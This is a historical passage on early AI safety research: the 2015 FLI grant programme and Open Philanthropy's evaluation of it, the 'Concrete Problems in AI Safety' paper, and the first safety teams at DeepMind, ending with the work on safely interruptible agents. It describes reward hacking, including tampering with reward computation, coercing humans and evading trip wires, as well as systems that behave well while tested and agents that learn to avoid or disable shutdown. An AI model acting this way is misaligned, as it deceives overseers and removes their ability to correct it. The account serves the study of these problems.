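Kumar (2015), writing for FLI in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that the researchers' agreement had moved Musk to fund the programme. Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He had feared AI before the letter, so the signatures probably helped him justify the funding more than they motivated it.

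The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's $10 million in a first round, and invited proposals that same January. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) required projects to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI far exceeded its current abilities, but a project on a near-term problem could qualify if its solution looked like a first step. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because FLI wanted to attract newcomers. It also wanted projects that ordinary science funders would reject as too long-term, speculative or unfashionable.

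Applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March, and those FLI invited to continue sent a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Nearly 300 applied, asking for a total of $105 million. FLI had 16 reviewers, and on 1 July it announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made AI risk a priority that March, followed the competition closely. By May it had decided that FLI would have to turn down promising proposals for lack of money, and it eventually added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives a second reason for the grant. Musk's money came in equal parts, $2 million a year for three years, so if FLI used it for one-year projects, it would struggle to spend all the money for the second and third years. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for the short projects instead. Lempel also helped redesign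 some projects' budgets so that applicants could spread their spending over three years.

Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky about smiling faces in 2013, was by now an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He helped Lempel read the first-round applications and joined FLI's review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and ten did. The panel later funded four of the ten and rejected four, while the other two either failed or withdrew. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have got through without him. If so, Amodei was responsible for more than a tenth of the awards, a year before he and his co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

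### What the money bought

The awards in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million, though FLI also gives totals of $7.1 million and $6.5 million without explaining the difference. Thirty-two research projects received $4.8 million, and four conferences and educational programmes received $450,000. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for an Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. MIRI received two awards totalling about $300,000, less than 5% of the money.

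The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* summarizes the projects. The following are some of those closest to the technical problem.

| Lead researcher | Award | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | Learning methods that cope with new conditions and detect their own failures |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Simple models of agents that let people correct them |
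| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Inferring what people value from imperfect choices |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Acting cautiously when something unanticipated happens |
| Daniel Weld, Washington | $200,000 | Planning software that avoids harmful side effects |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Systems that do what a human overseer would have told them to do |

Evans took on one of the difficulties Russell had listed in San Juan. Existing methods for inferring preferences assumed that people choose the best available action. Under that assumption, a program observing a man who keeps putting off his tax return may infer that he prefers to file late and pay a fine. Evans proposed to build procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning into the model of the person, so that the program could separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. He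 planned to test the program's inferences against people's own accounts of their preferences.

Dietterich's project dealt with "unknown unknowns", features of the world that the designer never thought of. Most planning systems choose the action with the best expected result according to their model, which is dangerous if the model leaves out something important. Dietterich wanted a system to monitor more variables than its task requires, so that it could detect anything unusual. It would then rule out actions that might be unsafe before choosing the best of the rest, and request help from a person.

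Christiano proposed a compromise between having a person approve every decision, which is safe but becomes slow and expensive, and letting a system pursue a goal alone, which is dangerous if the goal is wrong. The system would instead predict what its operator would have decided if asked. But the prediction may be wrong, and the operator may not understand the decision well enough to have a useful opinion.

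FLI funded people with different theories of the problem. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to turn some pen-and-paper answers to the Löbian obstacle into working software. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who saw the obstacle as one of several reasons to give up on proofs, received $196,650. He proposed machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supports. Selman, who thought that superintelligence was a problem for "a few people" to define, received $24,950 to study it. He planned to estimate how quickly AI might advance beyond human level using computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing power different problems need.

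Deep learning was scarce here too. Only one of the 37 titles mentions it, a project by Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech on predicting when a deep network will be wrong. Open Philanthropy had noticed in 2015 that cutting-edge topics such as deep learning were somewhat under-represented, and thought small budgets might be part of the reason. FLI had told finalists, on the advice of its expert reviewers, that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the money hardly justified the paperwork, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds. But Open Philanthropy never got to ask those applicants why they left, and the priorities document had offered deep learning researchers little to begin with.

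Some awards were very small. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) calculated that her $49,310 award, with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, plus occasional workshops.

### The argument reaches the machine learning conferences

In December 2015 almost 4,000 people attended NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Weller, Osborne and Shanahan, who had all been in San Juan, organised a symposium there called "Algorithms Among Us" with help from FLI. Its three panels covered the near-term effects of AI, how far off general AI was, and research priorities. Unlike the San Juan discussions, these took place in public, and prominent deep learning researchers took part. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, Krakovna (2015) recorded what several of them said. She had helped with the event, but her account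 includes plenty of disagreement.

Ng, then at Baidu, had already compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At NIPS he made the same comparison with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars. He argued that even the best forecasters can't see more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan replied that if nobody can see past five years, nobody can rule out general AI in 20. This is a good reply, because Ng's premise supports uncertainty rather than calm. But Ng also thought that somebody should be working on long-term safety, even if he didn't want to do it himself. His two positions are compatible, which suggests that researchers who joke about worries over general AI may still support safety research.

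LeCun compared the path to general AI to crossing mountains in fog, where a traveller can see the nearest peaks but not how many lie behind them. Legg gave the most specific advice. He wanted research on keeping an AI's goals stable, interrupting it safely, containing it, and turning thought experiments like those in *Superintelligence* into formal problems. He thought the press exaggerated how soon the dangers would arrive, but that researchers still gave the underlying problems too little attention.

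The liveliest technical argument was about interpretability, the study of how to make a system's reasoning understandable to people. Liang considered it necessary because the public increasingly depends on these systems and needs an explanation of what they do. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, which engineers could achieve more easily by making systems better at transferring what they learn to new tasks. He added that supposedly transparent methods, such as decision trees, are not always easy to follow. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft said that the field needed a clearer definition before it could conclude anything. People could join this argument without believing in superintelligence, and machine learning researchers could settle parts of it with experiments.

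The following year Steinhardt organised a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's main meetings. Open Philanthropy said that the FLI programme supported the workshop and that the workshop seemed to have helped the field grow. Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, so this is not an independent judgement, and Open Philanthropy gave no figures for attendance or papers. The list of awards has no entry for the workshop, and Steinhardt's own award of $88,050 was for a summer school.

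### Open Philanthropy's verdict

By April 2017 the projects had been running for a year and a half. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. These numbers are hard to interpret because giving one talk at a workshop counts as much as organising the workshop, and the paper count doesn't show how many were about safety.

Open Philanthropy tried to judge the projects themselves. It published its impressions by group and mostly avoided naming projects, to protect the researchers' reputations.

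| Group | Awards | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Most useful for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help AI safety grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Might have funded them itself; unlikely to have happened without the programme |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway; unlikely to have funded them itself |
| Effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
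| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer school | 2 | Valuable; Open Philanthropy later funded both |

(Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of the AI risk thinkers belonged to it.)

The groups cover at most 29 of the 37 awards, which leaves at least eight that Open Philanthropy did not single out for praise or doubt. The best estimate of what the programme added is the 13 projects in the first two rows, about a third of the total. Dewey, who made the judgement about the first four, had little confidence in any of these assessments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He had also helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication, so an outside reviewer might well have been harsher.

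Open Philanthropy separately reviewed its own contribution. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to give money. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the results justified the money but was less sure they justified the considerable time he had spent.

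The letter and grants may also have had effects beyond the funded projects. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that the publicity might have influenced a military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. It also thought that press articles on AI risk had recently become more accurate and sympathetic, but didn't know how much the grants had contributed.

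The small budgets surprised Open Philanthropy. Many projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. A professor with that much money can add a topic to a lab's work but can't easily change the lab's direction.

This may be connected with Open Philanthropy's most serious worry, that some researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as AI safety. Under the competition's terms, a group that already tested software for faults, for example, could present the same tests as a first step towards reliable advanced AI, and the reviewers would have had trouble proving otherwise. Relabelled work can still be useful, but a researcher who won a grant this way had not started working on AI safety, so the 37 awards overstate how many people had changed what they did. Open Philanthropy did not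 estimate how many projects were like this.

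## How did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restate the concern as machine learning research?

In early 2016, a machine learning researcher who wanted to work on safety still had no list of experiments to try. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by six researchers and dated 21 June, provided one. It described five ways a learning system can cause an accident, proposed remedies for each, and suggested where to begin testing them.

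Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, worked at OpenAI, a research laboratory about six months old. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

At least three of the people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had come to machine learning by unusual routes. Amodei, who had reviewed grant applications for FLI in 2015, had a physics doctorate from Princeton. He had studied the brain because he wanted to understand intelligence, and switched to AI when it began to work, going first to Baidu and then to Google, according to Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Olah had dropped out of university, learned about neural networks from a textbook author in Toronto, and spent two years as an intern at Google Brain, according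 to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. Christiano came from theoretical computer science, and his FLI grant supported his work on the paper.

### A paper that needed allies

The paper began with Amodei and Olah, who had been friends for years and sat at neighbouring desks. Amodei joked in Anthropic's video *Building Anthropic* that he had started the paper to put off another project, which he has since forgotten.

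He gave more serious reasons in an interview two months after publication (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He described speech recognisers that did very well on unaccented American voices in a quiet room and terribly on accented or noisy speech. At Google he had seen photo software label people of colour as gorillas. He found a fair amount of earlier research on failures like these, but it was scattered across parts of the field that had little to do with each other. Much of it dealt with one application, and much predated the recent successes of deep learning.

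Amodei had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He found them thought-provoking, but believed that researchers studying how machine learning goes wrong should for now stick to systems like the ones people were already building. He wanted the paper to fill the gap between the scattered technical literature and arguments about the far future.

Olah remembers the paper as "almost a kind of political project". He explained in Anthropic's video that many researchers did not take safety seriously at the time, so he and Amodei looked for problems that people already considered reasonable and for credible co-authors at several institutions. Olah also spent a long time talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper, which reports no new results. The group had only about 30 members when he was an intern, though it had presumably grown by 2016.

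The Puerto Rico conference helped the paper, at least indirectly. Of the nine people who gave detailed comments on the draft, four (Legg, Sutskever, Orseau and Krakovna) had been at the conference in San Juan, and a fifth, Norvig, had helped to organise it.

Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June, in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative", and wrote that the five problems were minor at present but would matter more in future systems.

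### Where accidents come from

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. This excludes deliberate misuse, privacy, fairness and the effect of AI on jobs, all of which they thought important. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes three ways a designer's system may come to do harm. The designer may write the wrong objective function, so that even a system that learned perfectly would do harm. The designer may be able to judge the system's behaviour correctly, but doing so takes so many resources that the system has to guess most of the time. The objective may also be fine, but the system does harm because it has learned too little or has learned from unsuitable data. The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that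 cleans offices.

| Problem | Source of the accident | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Wrong objective | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Good feedback is too expensive | Throw away somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | Learning process | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
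| Distributional shift | Learning process | Use harsh factory methods in an office |

Amodei and colleagues expected all five problems to get worse because reinforcement learning was becoming more popular, agents were moving into more complex environments, and systems were starting to act on their own. A speech recogniser's mistake produces a bad transcript, but a system running an industrial plant can do damage before anyone can correct it.

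### Side effects

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point for every step. The direct path takes four steps and breaks a vase. The path around the vase takes six.

| Path | Score | Score with a penalty of 3 for the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 4 steps | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 |
| Around the vase, 6 steps | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The robot walks around the vase only because of the penalty. Without it, breaking the vase would not lower the robot's score, because the formula does not include the vase. The penalty also has to be large enough. If the detour took eight steps, it would score only 2, and the robot would break the vase and lose the 3 points instead.

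A bigger difficulty is that the penalty covers only the vase. The same robot could short out a socket or scrape the walls, and no designer can list everything in a building that it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for one general penalty that would also cover unlisted things. They thought this could work because people have usually arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good. A solution for one robot might also carry over to another, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

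The obvious general penalty is a charge for changing anything:

$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \, d(s_i, s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state of the room at the start, $s_i$ is its state now, $d$ measures the difference between them, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. But this also penalizes the robot for changes that people make. If someone hangs up a coat, the robot can gain points by taking it down, because that returns the room to its starting state.

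A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The person would have hung up the coat anyway, so the coat no longer counts. But the designer has to define "nothing", because a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. The designer could instead use a slow but safe way of working as the comparison, if one is available.

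Even then, the result depends on how the designer describes the room and measures distance. A spinning fan counts as constant change if the description includes the angle of every blade, but not if it records only that the fan is on. Moving the box is also a change, and if the formula subtracted more than 4 points for it, the robot in the example would do best to stay where it was. Somebody still has to decide which differences matter and how much, which is close to writing the list of human preferences that the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

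Amodei and colleagues had several other ideas. A system could learn the penalty from many different tasks, with the part that avoids damage kept separate from the part that does the job. Or designers could penalise the power to cause side effects, and so discourage a robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to use the water there. Researchers already had a measure of such power, which they call empowerment:

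$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's possible actions, $S'$ is the state that results, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much someone could learn about the actions from the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but it would have more if it had the key.

Empowerment measures how precise an agent's control is, not how much harm it can do. An agent with a single button that cuts the power to a million homes has two options, press or don't press, so its empowerment is at most one bit. If somebody is writing down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum, even though the only effect is some writing on paper. An agent that loses points for empowerment might also smash a vase now to remove its ability to smash it later.

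People want to avoid side effects that harm others, and don't mind ones that everyone likes. One way to target this harm directly is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had sketched in San Juan, but Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems with a rich enough model of people were a long way off. Another is to make the agent uncertain about its reward function but have it assume that random changes are usually bad, which gives it a reason to be careful.

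"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a simple experiment in which an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases without being told to avoid them. The vases are in new places on every attempt, so the agent can't memorise a safe route. If a general penalty for side effects works there, researchers can try it in more realistic settings.

### Reward hacking

Russell and colleagues had already described a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again. Amodei and colleagues argued that such mistakes have general causes that can be researched, even though each one might look like a designer's careless choice of objective.

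One cause is that a robot can't observe its goal directly. People can reward it only for what its camera shows of the office, not for the office actually being clean, and the robot controls the camera. Another cause is that more complicated programs have more bugs, and to the agent, exploiting a bug in the code that computes the reward is as valid a way to earn reward as any other.

A third cause is what economists call Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A designer who notices that robots use a lot of bleach when they clean well might reward a robot for using bleach, and end up with one that pours bleach down the drain. Feedback loops can also make a measure misleading. If an advertising system prints popular adverts in larger type, those adverts become more popular still, until the number of clicks is a poor measure of which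 adverts people find useful.

The last cause of reward hacking in the paper is the one the AI risk thinkers had worried about most. A reward is always computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that can act widely enough could tamper with that computation. Researchers call this wireheading. If the reward comes from a person, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Amodei and colleagues considered this form particularly difficult to prevent.

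"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave real examples of milder forms of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. Researchers who used an evolutionary program to design a timekeeping circuit got a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Reinforcement learning agents were already winning video games by exploiting glitches. Designers of such simple systems could usually correct the problem without much harm, but Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

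The paper lists ten possible defences, most with an obvious weakness. Designers can cap the reward, which rules out bizarre strategies with enormous payoffs but doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to get a perfect score within the cap. They can combine several measures of success, which helps unless one trick fools them all. They can also train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, which stops the agent from influencing it but also prevents the function from improving.

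Some of the other ideas are more ambitious. The reward function could be a second learning agent that searches for situations where the first expects a high reward but a person would give a low one. An agent that plans ahead could lose points for planning to overwrite its reward function, before it does so. Designers could also deliberately leave a loophole as a trip wire and stop any agent that uses it. Amodei and colleagues noted that a capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it, and do something less obvious.

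"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests an experiment based on the "delusion box", a theoretical device that lets an agent change what it perceives. With this device, standard agents make themselves see high rewards and ignore the outside world. Amodei and colleagues wanted simulated worlds where this option arises naturally, for example because an agent can bend the light around itself. They also wanted learning methods that would still pursue the real goal in those worlds.

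### Scalable oversight

A person could judge how well the robot had cleaned an office by inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can do this for every attempt during training, so designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. These signals are also easier for the robot to game.

The main proposal, which draws on an essay by Christiano, is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts, but the designers judge it on all of them. To do well, it has to work out what predicts the reward. A cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and that visible dirt predicts the answer. It could then learn mostly from visible dirt, with very few inspections. The occasional inspection is also supposed to discourage cheating, because sweeping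 dirt under the rug would make the room look clean without improving the robot's real score.

Amodei and colleagues also discussed hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent sets tasks for sub-agents and rewards them for finishing. The top-level agent can manage with rare feedback because the sub-agents get frequent feedback from the agents above them. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that sub-agents may do things that don't serve the top-level agent's goals, so the original problem can recur among the sub-agents.

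This problem had the easiest first experiment of the five. A standard exercise in reinforcement learning is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Researchers could show the agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts and see whether it learns almost as quickly as usual. They could then move on to Atari games, where an agent might request the number of points it got for blowing up a particular ship and learn the rest of the scoring from a handful of such answers.

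### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try things whose results it doesn't know. In an Atari game the worst outcome is a lost life, but a robot helicopter that tries the wrong thing may crash and be unable to continue. Common methods don't account for this risk, because they have the agent act at random now and then or treat every untried action as promising.

Engineers usually deal with the danger by adding special rules, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them, but it is unlikely to work for a system that runs a power grid.

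More research existed on this problem than on the other four, so Amodei and colleagues mostly summarised it. One approach changes what the agent maximises. Suppose a safe manoeuvre always earns 5 points, while a risky one earns 10 points 99 times in 100 and otherwise loses 300. An ordinary agent will choose the risky one because it averages 6.9 points, but an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes will choose the safe one.

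Other approaches reduce the need for risky experiments. The agent can learn from expert demonstrations or practise in a simulator. It can explore freely in regions where it could recover from even the worst action, as a drone can when it is high above the ground. It can also ask a person before doing anything dangerous, although this may be impractical if it has to ask too often or act before the person can answer.

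"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment using a varied collection of toy worlds with traps. The traps should follow enough of a pattern that a clever agent could foresee them without falling in.

### Distributional shift

Machine learning systems often perform badly in conditions that differ from their training, and they often assign high confidence to their errors. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that perform reasonably well in new conditions and can detect when they are performing badly.

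Part of the difficulty is finding out how well a system will do before anyone has collected correct answers from the new setting. Let $x$ be an input, such as a recording, and $y$ the correct output, such as a transcript. The training data follow a distribution $p_0$ and the new data follow $p^*$. If only the mix of inputs has changed, and any given recording still has the same correct transcript, researchers can estimate the new error $\ell$ by reweighting the old examples:

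$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

For example, suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for unaccented speakers and 40% wrong for accented ones. If 1% of the training recordings have an accent, the average error on those recordings is 5.35%. If half of the customers have an accent, each accented recording should count 50 times as much and the others about half as much, which gives the true figure of 22.5%. But in a set of 1,000 recordings, only ten would have an accent, and those ten would carry half the weight in the estimate, so it could easily be far off. If the training set has no accented speakers, the method fails.

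Researchers also cannot test the assumption behind the method without correct answers from the new setting. Amodei and colleagues disliked this because a system relying on a false assumption may fail without warning. They were interested in methods from econometrics that assume less about the data, and in ways to estimate a model's error rate directly from unlabelled examples. They also suggested training on many kinds of data at once, which had helped in speech recognition.

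A system that detects unfamiliar conditions still has to respond to them. It might ask a person or fall back on a cautious routine. A robot that can't make out what someone is saying could move closer, but Amodei and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning agents of the time did little of this kind.

The experiment for this problem came from Amodei's speciality, speech recognition. The task was to train a good recogniser on a standard dataset and make its confidence accurate on noisy and accented speech too, so that when it was 80% confident it would be right about 80% of the time. Doing this without making the recogniser worse on ordinary speech would produce a useful product as well as a safety result.

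### Smiling faces and bleach

Yudkowsky had told Amodei an earlier version of the bleach story in person, about an AI that fills the world with smiling faces. In both stories, a measure tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but stops tracking it when a system optimizes hard for the measure.

The newer version is much easier for an engineer to accept, because somebody might build the machine and economists already have a name for the failure. It also answers Amodei's own objection to Yudkowsky's example by explaining why designers give capable systems brittle goals. They can't measure cleanliness or happiness directly, so they reward something they can measure.

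But the rewording left out Yudkowsky's point about timing. His AI behaves well while it is weak and changes its behaviour only once it is too powerful to correct. The cleaning robot wastes some bleach in its first week, and the designer notices and fixes the reward. A reader of that story would reasonably conclude that designers should test their systems more, but Yudkowsky was arguing that tests on a weak system might not reveal the problem at all.

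Traces of the older argument remain in the paper's remarks about coercing people and seeing through trip wires. Each remark is a sentence or two long, and the discussion around them mostly assumes that designers will get another chance.

### How people received it

In the summer of 2016 the White House held four public meetings on AI. Conn watched all of them and noticed that researchers kept insisting on discussing only short-term issues, but then described their own work and brought up control, transparency and bias, which matter for advanced systems too. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which used a cleaning robot as its example, suited this audience well.

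In an interview published by Conn, Amodei told the risk researcher Seth Baum that the response had been better than he expected. The press presented the authors as serious engineers dealing with practical risks, and said little about killer robots. Etzioni, who had mocked the fear of superintelligence, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to the subject's vagueness, and that the paper showed them problems they could write papers about. The AI risk thinkers were also pleased. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a "milestone".

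Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper, so he was probably somewhat optimistic. Approval was also easy to give, as it had been with the open letter, because people could want a robot that doesn't break vases without believing in superintelligence. Amodei had not met anyone who thought that nobody should work on these problems, but he had met people who thought others should do it. He didn't mind, as long as enough researchers were interested.

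### The objection about superintelligence

In the paper's introduction, Amodei and colleagues set superintelligence aside in a few sentences. They wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation.

An AI risk thinker could object that this leaves out the most dangerous cases. Some problems arise only when a system can outwit the people in charge of it. It might recognise a test and behave well until the test is over, or it might prevent people from switching it off. The paper mentions the switching-off problem only in passing, as interesting in its own right. Even the section on oversight assumes that a person could judge the system's work correctly given a few hours. A person can judge whether an office is clean, but may not be able to judge a plan that no human is clever enough to follow.

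Amodei argued that the failures are the same at every level of ability. He told Wiblin that a very capable AI, an agent in a video game and a robot cleaning a house can all go wrong because somebody gave them the wrong objective. He saw Bostrom's scenarios as problems like side effects and reward hacking occurring in a system more powerful than people. He agreed that such a system could destroy humanity if its makers handled safety badly enough, but disagreed with people at MIRI who considered this the default outcome or thought avoiding it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem.

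Amodei also argued that researchers make progress by testing an idea, seeing which part of it was wrong and trying again, which in 2016 they could do with existing systems but not with superintelligent ones. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he thought safety research should be worthwhile as ordinary machine learning even to someone with no interest in the long term, because this would keep it grounded. He worried that the field had put most of its effort into making predictions and choosing actions, and very little into giving systems complicated goals. If that continued, people might build very capable AI with hardly any experience of telling it what they wanted.

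Amodei argued that companies will tend to invest too little in safety and transparency, because these are hard subjects that pay off more in the long run than in the short run. He was replying to a different objection, that companies would do such work anyway because they need products that behave well. He added that the field had many more promising ideas than researchers, so what people studied depended heavily on their interests.

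The reply about method is convincing for problems that weak systems already have, but less so for problems that appear only above some level of ability. An agent that can't tell when it is being tested provides little evidence about one that can. Still, nobody could have experimented on the more capable kind of agent in 2016. The alternative was theoretical work, which MIRI continued, though it also published a machine learning agenda the following month.

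Olah later said in Anthropic's video that the paper's list had not held up very well and that its entries were "not really the right problems". He thought the paper mattered because it helped build consensus that the subject was real and worth taking seriously.

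## How did the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI begin?

In 2014, someone who wanted to work full-time on AI safety had few places to apply besides MIRI and FHI. By mid-2017, DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety teams, where researchers could do this work with the computers, colleagues and salary of a leading machine learning laboratory.

### Theorists at DeepMind

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg told an interviewer for the forum LessWrong in 2011 that he considered AI the number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, news reports said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology. Google did not name the board's members, so outsiders could not tell what, if anything, the board did.

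Laurent Orseau joined DeepMind that September, four months before the conference in San Juan. He specialised in the mathematics of ideal agents. In 2011 he and Mark Ring had devised the delusion box, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later proposed turning into an experiment.

In November 2016 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired three more people for an AI safety group. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had worked as an engineer at Google. Jan Leike, a research associate at FHI, had written theoretical papers on reinforcement learning with Marcus Hutter, who had earlier supervised Legg's doctorate. Pedro Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and statistical physics to decision-making. Business Insider could not establish when the group had formed.

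So most of the early team came from theory or statistics rather than deep learning. Some had worked on AI risk before they joined. Krakovna and Leike already belonged to the risk institutes, and Orseau had been writing about agents that deceive themselves since before deep learning took off. DeepMind gave them jobs in a laboratory that built the systems they were worried about.

### Interrupting an agent that learns

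Russell had argued in San Juan that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. A simple learning agent can learn to do the same by trial and error, without understanding what a switch is. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong worked out how to prevent this. Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), was also a research associate at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). The two presented their results that June at an established machine learning conference in New York, according to FHI's announcement.

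Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor jobs therefore earn about 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry. The robot would also have a reason to learn to disable the shutdown button if it could.

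Orseau and Armstrong proposed to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in the world. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the probability that the agent, left to itself, takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Its actual behaviour is then

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a|s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

Here $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the emergency routine, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. $I(s)$ is the designers' rule for when to interrupt, and $\theta$ is the probability that a call to interrupt takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, as $\theta$ rises towards 1, its own policy $\pi$ still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. People can stop such an agent repeatedly, and it still learns to act as if nobody will ever stop it again.

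Whether an agent has this property depends on a small detail of how it learns. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari system, judges each move by the reward it brings and the best action available afterwards. Sarsa, another standard method, moves its estimates towards a different target:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes in the next situation $s'$, even if a person has forced it.

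Orseau and Armstrong showed the consequence with a small example that can be pictured as two rooms. The agent earns 0.9 points a step by staying in room one, or 1 point a step by moving back and forth between the rooms. People interrupt it only in room two, and an interrupted step earns nothing. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before.

| Plan | Value without interruptions | Value if at least half of the interruptions take effect |
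|---|---|---|
| Stay in room one | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Move between rooms | 2 | less than 1.75 |

An agent using Sarsa learns the values in the right-hand column, so it stays in room one, where nobody can interrupt it. Q-learning bases the value of room two on the best action available there, regardless of what people force the agent to do, so the agent keeps going there. To become safely interruptible, Sarsa only has to learn from an action drawn from its own policy after an interruption, instead of from the action people imposed.

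The proof requires $\theta$ to start below 1, because if people always succeeded in stopping the agent at a certain spot, it could never learn what lies beyond. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, an interruption works 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% of the time after 10,000. The button is therefore least reliable when the agent is least experienced, which is when an operator is most likely to need it. Designers can choose a schedule that starts higher, but the agent then explores more slowly.

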